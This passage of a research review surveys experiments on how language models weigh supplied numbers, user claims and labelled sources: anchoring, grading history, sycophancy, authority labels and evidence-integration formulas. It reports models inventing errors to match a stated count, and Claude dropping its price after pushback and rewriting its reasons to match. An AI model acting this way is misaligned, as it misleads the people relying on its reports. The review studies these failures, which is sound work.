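Telling the model about the experiment made almost no difference here, but it mattered much more in another of Bose's tests, in which other participants unanimously gave a wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120b never agreed with them when the task seemed routine, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. Models can evidently reproduce a result described in their training data, but this doesn't seem to explain the anchoring figures.

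The index of nearly 1 on invented quantities may not reflect extreme anchoring because, as Bose points out, the anchor was the only information the model had. A sensible guesser asked for the price of a commodity that doesn't exist might well answer with the only number in the prompt. The model wasn't copying blindly, since in 3 to 4% of these cases it rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

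Inventing the quantities therefore addresses the memorisation objection but strengthens the relevance objection. The two extremes also leave out the most interesting case, where the model knows the answer roughly but isn't sure. People anchor substantially in that situation. Bose suggests using questions with graded levels of knowledge but hasn't yet run that test. Knowledge may not be quite the right variable, because Owusu and Feldman found that confident models resist anchors whether or not their answers are correct.

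A test that answered both objections would use obscure but real quantities, measure how well the model knows each one, and describe the anchor as random. Jhang's experiment, which has most of these features, found an index of 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, far below the 0.951 that Bose found for the same model on invented quantities. The two experiments differed in both their questions and how they described the number, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more. But the contrast suggests that this model relies on a supplied number mainly when it has no better information, which is closer to using evidence than to anchoring.

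### Earlier scores in a grading prompt

Outside the laboratory, numbers are rarely as irrelevant as a slot machine's, and an earlier grader's score is a more typical example. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 texts of fairly good quality on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. Some prompts contained no history. Others included a block of metadata that marked the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a random earlier score, which was always below 4 because passing work doesn't come back for revision.

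The text was identical in every condition, so the history should have made no difference to its quality. Seven of the eight models still gave the text lower scores when the history was included.

| Model | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
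| Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The last two changes in pass rate are within the margin of error. The results give little support to the idea that stronger models shift less, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had the largest shifts. Among the Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter version shifted most, but the 8-billion version shifted less than the 70-billion one. The shift also varied by type of text, averaging about −0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only −0.05 for code reviews.

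These figures show the effect of the whole block, not just the number. Telling the model that a text is a revision, or a fourth attempt, might lower the grade even without a score. The researchers tested a prompt that only called the text a revision, but the full block adds both the attempt number and the score. They note that separating their effects would require the same block with an irrelevant number.

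Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 give a hint, because they changed only the earlier score. If the number itself pulls the grade, the model should give a lower grade after an earlier score of 1.0 than after one of 3.9.

For one summary, the grade averaged 4.25 without any history and fell to 3.82 with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, which average about 2.48. That drop is 24% of the distance from the original grade to the average earlier score. The grade also rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The 24% and the 0.27 are close, as expected if the model gives the earlier score about a quarter of the weight.

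With one piece of creative writing, the size of the number hardly mattered. The average grade was 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 with the full block. The probability that the grade began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and was nearly the same for all four earlier scores. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the text having failed before, or to the block in general, rather than moving towards a particular value. Calling both results anchoring would hide this difference. Rounding or hiding the exact score would help with the summary but perhaps not with the creative text, where removing the whole history would be safer.

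Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels on 441 marketing messages that a human had classified as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label on purpose, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

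It was reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the older classifier's labels some weight. The results from the two groups together imply that, without any labels, GPT-4.1 was right on about 215 of the 441 messages (49%), while the classifier was right on 219. Every label in this experiment was wrong, whereas in real use about half would have been right. The experiment therefore shows how much damage wrong labels can do, but not whether GPT-4.1 relied on them too much.

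### A stated number of errors

A prompt can also contain a number that looks like part of the instructions. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026, not the Yang who wrote the loan experiment) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. Some prompts only asked whether there were errors. Others stated that the text had "exactly" a certain number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

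The high and low numbers differ by four, so dividing the change in the reported count by four gives an anchoring index.

| Model | Change in reported errors | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.28 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.04 |

When the stated number was too high, the GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in 93 to 100% of cases. They sometimes made up errors to reach it. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it found the same one and added five false ones, including four extra spaces that weren't in the text.

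The stated number hardly affected the Gemini models' error counts, but this doesn't make them better proofreaders. They reported between two and three errors too few in nearly every condition, including when the stated number was correct.

Stating the correct number of errors improved the models' error counts much more than their corrections. Yang repeated the test on 83 passages and asked for corrected text. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score based only on the number of errors rose by 0.22 on average when the prompt supplied the true count, while a score based on whether the model made the right corrections rose by only 0.04. For example, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many per passage without a stated number. With the correct number, it reported almost exactly the right total but was no better at identifying which words were wrong.

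A number that was too low sometimes improved scores more than the correct one. In the main test, GPT-4o's score for locating errors was 0.36 with no number, 0.38 with the correct number and 0.44 with one that was two too low. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. The score penalises false alarms more than missed errors, so a low number probably helped by making the models drop their more doubtful findings. A wrong number can therefore improve a result by offsetting a bias in the other direction, but it can't be relied on to do so.

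Yang's experiment doesn't show whether this is anchoring, because a model that reads "this text has exactly six errors" may take it as a fact or as an instruction to list six. The near-perfect matches suggest that the model was repeating the number for one of these reasons, since anchoring typically pulls estimates only part of the way toward a number. A follow-up could keep the same numbers but attribute them to a random generator or to a different passage. If the reported counts still followed the numbers, anchoring would be the better explanation.

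## Whose number models believe

Unlike a random number, a number from a user, a consultant or another program deserves weight according to its accuracy. Prompts rarely state that accuracy and usually just label the source, for example as "my manager" or "a verified source".

Using a label can be reasonable. A consulting firm probably knows more about pricing than an intern, so its suggestion should count for more if the prompt contains no other information about either. Labels lead to errors when they are misleading or outweigh better evidence, such as a record of past predictions.

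### Deference to users and to other sources

Research on labels began with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trace the usual explanation to early measurements by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2024. People give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, and the programs that developers train to predict those ratings also score such responses higher. Training on these ratings therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

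*Pander Score* (2026) measures more finely than earlier work, using log-odds, how far the probability a model expresses follows the probability the user seems to have in mind. A positive score isn't always a fault, because a user may know something the model doesn't.

Shapira and colleagues propose instead that a model treats the user's claim as one more piece of information and gives it too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. They attributed the sentence to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the wrong answer came from a lookup tool that the model called.

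All four models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed third party. Answers from a tool were especially influential, but a user who merely reported the tool's answer moved most models nearly as much. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

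The researchers also told the models in some prompts that only an independent grader would see the answer. The models still followed the user's wrong claim about as often, although they should have done so less if they were agreeing to please the user. A separate task confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is good evidence against flattery that depends on the user seeing the answer. Training for approval could still play a role, because a habit learned that way might persist when the user isn't looking.

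Models that follow users less also tend to follow credible sources less. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Kim found a similar contrast between Sonnet 5 and the later Opus 5.5 in the chemical-plant test. A low sycophancy score may therefore mean only that a model rarely changes its answer.

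### "Verified" sources

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared two sentences that endorsed the same wrong answer to a trivia question. One began "According to the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and said they were "pretty sure". The table shows how much each sentence raised the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
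|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models showed a smaller difference. A user's suggestion had 85% as much effect as a source's on Qwen3.5 and 75% as much on OLMo 3.1, while OLMo 2 responded about equally to both. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion from a source changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one changed the most.

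A web page or a tool's output can include the word "verified" whether or not anyone has checked the claim. But these figures come only from cases where the endorsed answer was wrong, so they don't show that the models rely on endorsements too much. Without any endorsement, GPT-5.4 got about 8% of the questions wrong, so following a source on every question would help it only if the source were right more than about 92% of the time. OLMo 3.1 got 53% wrong, so it would benefit from following almost any decent reference work. The prompt didn't include the source's accuracy for either model.

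*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from different types of source. Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users, which is plausible as a rough order of reliability. Most of the models also slightly favoured claims from women and from older people, although gender and age are much weaker grounds for believing a claim.

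Shapira and colleagues treat deference to users and deference to sources as one process, while Kumar and Chopra conclude that they are separate failures. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, which had no models in common. Shapira and colleagues used exam-style questions and selected the incorrect option that another model ranked as most plausible. Kumar and Chopra used trivia questions with free-form answers. A model may defer more to a user's unsupported claim on a hard exam question, where it is less certain, than on a trivia question it can easily answer.

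The studies also altered the models' internals in different ways. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users. The models then also responded less to experts, textbooks and tools, even when those sources were right. Kumar and Chopra instead worked with two patterns of internal activity, one associated with a source's endorsement and the other with a user's, and removed one at a time. In GPT-OSS, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 77.5 percentage points but slightly raised agreement with wrong users.

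Both results can be true if deference to users and deference to sources share some mechanisms but not all. Kumar and Chopra suggest this, because the source and user patterns were nearly identical overall. Shapira and colleagues' figures are also consistent with it. About a third of the 1,000 weights they selected using users were selected again using sources, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the selection for users with new examples. A developer therefore needs to test the two kinds of deference separately, since a good result with one doesn't guarantee the same with the other.

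### A suggested price

Those tests used questions with a right answer. In July 2026, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, tested numerical suggestions on a question with a range of reasonable answers. It asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as pricing strategists and recommend a price for a new premium T-shirt. The prompt gave a unit cost of $12, a target profit margin and a range of $40 to $95 for similar shirts. Without a suggestion, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58.

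Other prompts added one sentence, such as "An intern on the team suggested $X to be the right price." The suggested price ranged from $10 to $1,000 and came from one of seven sources. The researchers ran each combination 300 times, and the whole study produced more than 350,000 recommendations. The user always passed on someone else's price rather than their own, so this is more a test of source labels than of sycophancy.

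Even a suggestion of $58, GPT's usual price, raised its average recommendation by $3.55, so a shift towards a single suggested price can be misleading. The anchoring index mostly avoids this problem because a rise common to all suggestions cancels out. The table gives the index calculated from the study's average shifts, for suggestions about 20% and about 55% above and below each model's usual price.

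| Source of the suggestion | Claude, 20% away | Claude, 55% away | GPT, 20% away | GPT, 55% away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Another LLM | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| External consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| The user's manager | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
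| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Both models gave less weight to less plausible prices. For the pair of $10 and $160, the average index was 0.04 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average price by 48 cents and GPT's by $5.55. This is what the evidence explanation predicts, although GPT should probably have ignored the $1,000 suggestion.

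Both models also gave McKinsey's suggestions much more weight than an intern's. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that the source mattered to GPT mainly when the suggestion matched its usual price. They base this partly on the finding that a $70 suggestion raised GPT's recommendation by about $11 from nearly every source. But a $47 suggestion lowered GPT's price by $0.66 when it came from the intern and by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey. Across high and low suggestions combined, the difference between the intern and McKinsey was about as large for GPT as for Claude.

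Oddly, both models gave the unnamed "previous analysis" nearly as much weight as they gave McKinsey, though the prompt didn't state who had done it or how. Claude gave another LLM's suggestion about as much weight as an intern's. This experiment can't show which of these weights were right, because the shirt has no known best price and the sources have no track record.

The models relied modestly more on the suggestions when the brief contained less information, which is another hint that they used the suggestions as evidence, since a model that knows less should rely more on someone else's number. When the researchers left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring a customer, the average index for the nearer suggestions rose from 0.45 to 0.51 for Claude and from 0.69 to 0.78 for GPT. Replacing exact figures with broad ranges had a smaller effect in the same direction.

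### What a follow-up challenge does

The suggestion had the largest effect when it came after the model had answered. The researchers asked whether the model was sure, then repeated the suggestion with its source. If the model didn't adopt the suggested price, they challenged it up to four more times, in increasingly assertive terms. The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price.

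| Suggested price | Claude, in first prompt | Claude, one challenge | Claude, up to five | GPT, in first prompt | GPT, one challenge | GPT, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% below usual | 3% | 84% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 20% below usual | 23% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| 20% above usual | 15% | 98% | 100% | 7% | 32% | 68% |
| 55% above usual | 0% | 64% | 99% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
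| $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting only exact matches understates GPT's deference in the first prompt, because it often came close to the suggestion without matching it. When the suggestion was 20% above GPT's usual price, 85% of its recommendations were within $2 of the suggestion. But Claude's change was large by any measure. After one challenge, it adopted moderate suggestions almost every time, even when they came from an intern.

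Claude also changed its reasons to match the suggested number. In one conversation it first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for premium basics. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and described the same shirt as a luxury product whose quality justified the price. A manager who saw only the second answer could not tell that the number came from an intern.

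Cohen and Hage-Youssef treat $10 and $160 as equally indefensible, but $10 is harder to defend. The company would lose money on every shirt at $10, whereas at $160 it might sell very few but would profit on each. This difference partly explains why Claude's final adoption rates were 13% for $10 and 83% for $160.

The experiment doesn't show whether the timing or the wording had more effect. Every challenge combined doubt about the model's answer with a repeat of the suggestion, and no condition included "Are you sure?" without a price. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma was less likely to change an answer when it could see that answer. Claude could also see its earlier price but still abandoned it, so the expression of doubt may explain much of the effect. If a system routinely asks a model to double-check its answer against a supplied number, the model could copy a number that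 would otherwise have shifted its answer only modestly.

### Human experts and algorithms

None of these sources came with a track record. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tests how models treat sources with and without one. People often trust algorithms less than human experts, even when the algorithms are more accurate, and the paper examines whether language models do the same.

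Eight models first rated, from 1 to 100, their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. The prompt gave no information about either one's performance. In mid-2024, every model gave the human higher ratings on average, with gaps ranging from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 points for Llama 3 70B. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap, and calling it an expert algorithm narrowed it.

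In the second test, a model saw ten predictions from a human expert, ten from an algorithm and the actual outcomes. It then had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm for the next prediction. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the better one half the time. The models now favoured the algorithm. On predicting student performance, for example, they bet on it 70% of the time, whereas always choosing the better predictor would have meant betting on it 50% of the time.

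Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from their two regressions.

| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
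| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

When the human was the better predictor, the smaller 2024 models chose correctly less than half the time. They seem to have followed the label "algorithm" despite the track record they were shown. The preference disappeared when the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, so the labels probably caused it. The newer models nearly always chose the better predictor. They may still favour algorithms slightly, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.06).

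The trust ratings also changed. The average gap between ratings for humans and algorithms is now close to zero, and only GPT-5 has a statistically significant gap, which favours algorithms. All six newer models favour the algorithm more often than the human. The averages can still be near zero if the models favour humans on fewer tasks but by larger margins, and they did tend to favour humans on subjective tasks. The 2024 evidence that language models distrust algorithms comes from models that most developers no longer use.

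The ratings are a poor guide to what a model will do with a supplied prediction, because asking a model about trust in general is very different from showing it a record. The bets are more relevant, but they are easy because one predictor is 90% accurate and the other 50%, and real advisers are often much closer. The models also had to choose one predictor, whereas a model given a prediction also has its own estimate to weigh.

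### Learning from an imperfect partner

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) give models a harder test of using a record. In each of the benchmark's 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions in a row about relying on, checking or helping a partner. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then a job of type Y, then another X job. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means succeeding 90% of the time, and otherwise succeeds 30% of the time. If the first X job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to

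0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

A software update then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to a coin toss, which lowers this to 0.725. The partner should therefore succeed at the last job 73.5% of the time. Failure costs 12, so using the partner has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the guaranteed backup's 3.50. If the first X job had failed, the expected cost would be 5.88 and the backup would be better. The result of the Y job shouldn't affect the decision.

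Decision accuracy across the seven models ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 of 324 scenarios. Current models can use a partner's record very well, at least when the prompt contains every relevant probability.

The weaker models often reacted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Chu and Huang gave models 36 pairs of histories and checked whether they changed their choice when they should and kept it otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 did this correctly in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31. In one scenario, the standard contract was best after the partner succeeded and a performance contract was best after it failed. Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective one after failure.

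Models also paid for checks that weren't worth the money. Sonnet did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking cost more than it saved, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. More than half of all the unnecessary checks would have had no expected benefit even if they had been free. Haiku also made the opposite mistake, skipping a worthwhile check in eight of 42 scenarios.

The models may have made these errors because they miscalculated how reliable the partner was. To test this, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and supplied the exact probabilities at each step. In the example above, the prompt would include the 72.5% chance that the partner is good at X, but not the expected costs or the best choice. The supplied predictions were correct, and the model had no reason to doubt them.

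They helped very little. Among 396 pairs of valid decisions with the same history, 18 went from wrong to right and 10 went from right to wrong. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions and spoiled three, while Haiku corrected six and spoiled five. Qwen3.8's fully correct scenarios rose from 12 to 20 of 24, mostly because it gave more answers in a usable format.

Most decisions were already correct, which left little room for improvement. Each model answered only once per condition, so ordinary variation between calls could explain some of the changes in both directions. Still, when Haiku was given the probability and had to turn it into a choice, it improved six decisions and made five new errors, which suggests that knowing the right probability wasn't its main difficulty.

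### Track record or label?

Current models mostly use a track record when the prompt contains a clear one. The newer models in Bo and colleagues' test chose the better predictor regardless of its label, and Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy. But models don't always give a track record the right weight. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma often switched its answer in response to an adviser that was no better than chance.

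When a prompt gives no track record for a source, as is usual in deployed systems, models rely on the source's label, and a vague label such as "a previous analysis" can influence them nearly as much as the name of a famous firm. The least tested case is two sources with similar track records but different labels. A developer can test it by changing the source's name while keeping the number and the track record the same, then measuring how much the answer changes.

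## When a model keeps its own answer and what happens inside it

A model may adopt a source's answer to one question and keep its own on the next, even though the source's name and track record haven't changed. Much of the difference comes from how strongly the model favoured its own answer to begin with. Researchers can often measure this, because a language model writes by giving a probability to each possible continuation of the text. If a model gives "127" a probability of 90% before anyone else's number appears in the prompt, that 90% measures its confidence in the answer.

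### Confidence and resistance

Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval* (2024), gave six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each question came with a document containing an answer, which the researchers sometimes altered, for example by multiplying a drug dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. The table covers cases where either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both.

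| Model | Followed the document when it was right | Followed the document when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o did, but followed correct ones just as often. So a model can resist wrong numbers without ignoring correct ones. However, Shapira and colleagues found that newer models that follow users less also tend to follow credible sources less.

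These models are now old, but later studies have found similar patterns. Models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth or when they had given their own answer a higher probability. The effect of probability was modest. A 10-point rise lowered the share of answers that followed the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic.

The researchers also had the model answer with and without the document, then used its confidence to choose between the two answers. They ranked each answer's confidence against that of other answers of the same kind and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Wrong documents misled it much less often, but it also ignored more correct ones. The figures imply that the document was right in about half of these conflicts. If it were right in more than about three-quarters of them, the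 correction would lower accuracy.

Owusu and Feldman tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 factual questions. They put an irrelevant slot-machine number before each question and measured how much probability moved between nine possible answers. Less probability moved when a model had been more confident, but its accuracy made no detectable difference.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Doubling the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but only from 90% to 95%, so a confident model's probabilities would move less even if the slot-machine number changed the odds by the same factor.

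When the researchers analysed each model separately, the link between confidence and resistance became clearly stronger only in Qwen after post-training, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw Llama model already had as strong a link as its assistant version. When the raw models were analysed together, the link was close to zero, which made it look weaker than in the assistants. The raw models' confidence scales seem to differ, which hides the link in the combined data.

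The measure also doesn't account for the direction of movement. In the assistant versions, a low number lowered the model's estimate only 50 to 64% of the time, so some of the movement was instability rather than anchoring. Developers who want to use low confidence as a warning sign should first check that it predicts movement towards the supplied number in their own model.

### A formula for the final answer

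Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a supplied answer changes a model's probabilities. They tested it in more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models with about 3 to 70 billion parameters:

final probability of an answer ∝ (own probability)ᵏ × boost

An answer's own probability is the probability the model gave it before seeing the supplied answer. The boost equals 1 for every answer except the supplied one. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

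For a Bayesian, the power k is 1, so the model's own view counts in full and the source affects the result only through the boost. If k is below 1, receiving any supplied answer also lowers the model's confidence in its own ranking of the possible answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and a wrong answer 10%, a lead of 9 to 1. A calculator then supplies the wrong answer, which boosts that answer by a factor of 5. If k is 0.4, the lead first shrinks to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. The boost then divides it by 5, leaving about 0.48 to 1, so the wrong answer is now ahead.

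| Power | Lead before the boost | Lead after a boost of 5 | Final probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 0.65 | 4.2 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 | 24% |

To measure the power, Kawada and Kellis showed a model several values for the same arithmetic problem. They compared how strongly the model favored each value over the right answer before and after seeing it. Across nine models, the power ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. It was lower when the value came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had a power of 0.00 with tools, so its earlier preference between the tool's value and the right answer no longer mattered.

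The boosts were much larger than 5, typically at least a thousandfold. A boost this large isn't necessarily an error. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers, it has a 0.01% chance of reporting any particular wrong number. A Bayesian would therefore give its answer a boost of 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000.

A power below 1 isn't always an error either. If a model is overconfident, shrinking the lead of its preferred answer may improve its accuracy. A Bayesian could also appear to have a low power if it assumed that the source makes the same mistakes it does. A plausible wrong answer from such a source is unsurprising, so it should get a smaller boost than an implausible one. The measurements show that these models discount their own views, but not how much accuracy a system with a particular source loses as a result.

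The formula is also only approximate, because some of the boost spreads to other answers near the supplied one.

If a prompt contains two supplied answers, the power applies twice. With a power of 0.4, the 9 to 1 lead shrinks to 2.4 to 1 and then to 1.4 to 1. The boost from the first supplied answer also shrinks, so the second should have more influence. Tests on arithmetic problems confirmed that later messages had more influence, and that a second source added less than the first when the two agreed. The order in which a prompt lists a market price and a statistical forecast may therefore affect the result.

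### A model's own mistakes are the most persuasive

The formula also implies that a wrong answer needs a smaller boost if the model already assigns it a high probability. Kawada and Kellis tested this by sampling each model's unaided answers to find its most common wrong answer on each problem. They then supplied either that answer or another wrong number about as far from the correct one.

All nine models adopted their own common mistake more often than other wrong numbers. Gemma-4-31B adopted its mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong numbers 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted theirs 99% of the time, compared with 63 to 66% for the other wrong numbers. Depending on the model, the common mistake was more probable than the right answer on 77 to 96% of the problems before it was supplied, so supplying it usually reinforced an existing error.

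A Bayesian would also find a wrong answer more convincing if it already seemed likely. The danger is treating agreement between the source and the model as independent confirmation when both make the same mistakes, as two language models with similar training may well do. Experiments that supply random wrong numbers may therefore underestimate how often the model will copy a real predictor's mistakes.

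A model's own earlier answer can cause the same problem. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong answers that four open-weight models gave to hard research questions. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, sometimes with passages that contained the right answer.

Even with those passages in the prompt, adding the line "The answer is" followed by the model's old answer lowered the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron by 16.1 percentage points. When a user claimed to be certain of the old answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 12.6. When gpt-oss lost a correct answer this way, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the old mistake, so a developer who counts only repeated mistakes would miss most of these losses.

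The wording mattered most when the passages didn't settle the question. When they were on topic but lacked the answer, 58.6% of definite answers repeated the old mistake if it had been hedged ("My best guess is...") and 81.8% did if it had been stated confidently. The study didn't include other models' mistakes for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the mistake being the model's own. But in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B never changed a first answer it could see unless the advice opposed that answer.

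### When the same answer helps a weak model and harms a strong one

A supplied answer can help more when the model would otherwise be wrong, and hurt more when it would otherwise be right. Kawada and Kellis found that even a wrong answer can help if it is close to the correct one. On arithmetic problems that a model almost never solved alone, such an answer raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems it solved 76.3% of the time alone, the same kind of answer lowered its accuracy to 22.4%.

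A near miss probably helps by indicating roughly how large the answer is. This fits the finding that some of the boost spreads to nearby answers. A model that can already produce the correct answer doesn't need this clue, and the near miss can only lead it to a wrong one.

To decide whether to supply an answer, a developer can calculate how reliable the source has to be:

required reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong answer) / (accuracy after a right answer − accuracy after a wrong answer)

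Suppose a model is right 76% of the time alone, 22% when shown a wrong answer and 95% when shown a right one. For its answers to help, the source must be right more than (76 − 22)/(95 − 22) = 74% of the time. For the model that was right only 0.4% of the time alone, this threshold is negative, so even a source whose answers were always slightly wrong would help.

The required reliability therefore depends on the problem as well as the source. Kawada and Kellis considered a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise narrowly misses. They compared always supplying its answer and never supplying it with supplying it only when this helps. Compared with this selective rule, always supplying the answer lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the model, while never supplying it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. These figures assume an even spread of problems from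 hard to easy. If the model could already solve most of the problems, always supplying the answer would look worse.

### Checking an answer and still using it

Models sometimes adopt answers that they would reject if asked to check them. Kawada and Kellis showed this with logic puzzles in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A proposed solution to such a puzzle is easy to check, even though finding one can be hard.

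When given solutions that broke at least one clause, all twelve models returned them as their own answers 93 to 100% of the time. In separate conversations with room to work through the problem, eleven of the twelve judged 90 to 100% of the same solutions invalid. The models were just as likely to adopt the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every bad solution when asked to check it but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle.

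The rejection rates may overstate how well the models check solutions. Every solution in that comparison was bad, so a model that always answered "invalid" would score 100%. Eleven models still showed checking ability on a fairer test of individual clauses, scoring 67 to 100% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

However, the result doesn't show that a model reached a verdict and then overrode it. The check took place in another conversation, and a model solving the puzzle may never have done it. In tests on physics and biology problems, models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of working, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer.

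Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45% in the third of cases where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most. The model chose how much to write, so differences between the problems may explain part of the drop from 45% to 21%. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the gap between checking and use exists because models don't check unless something makes them.

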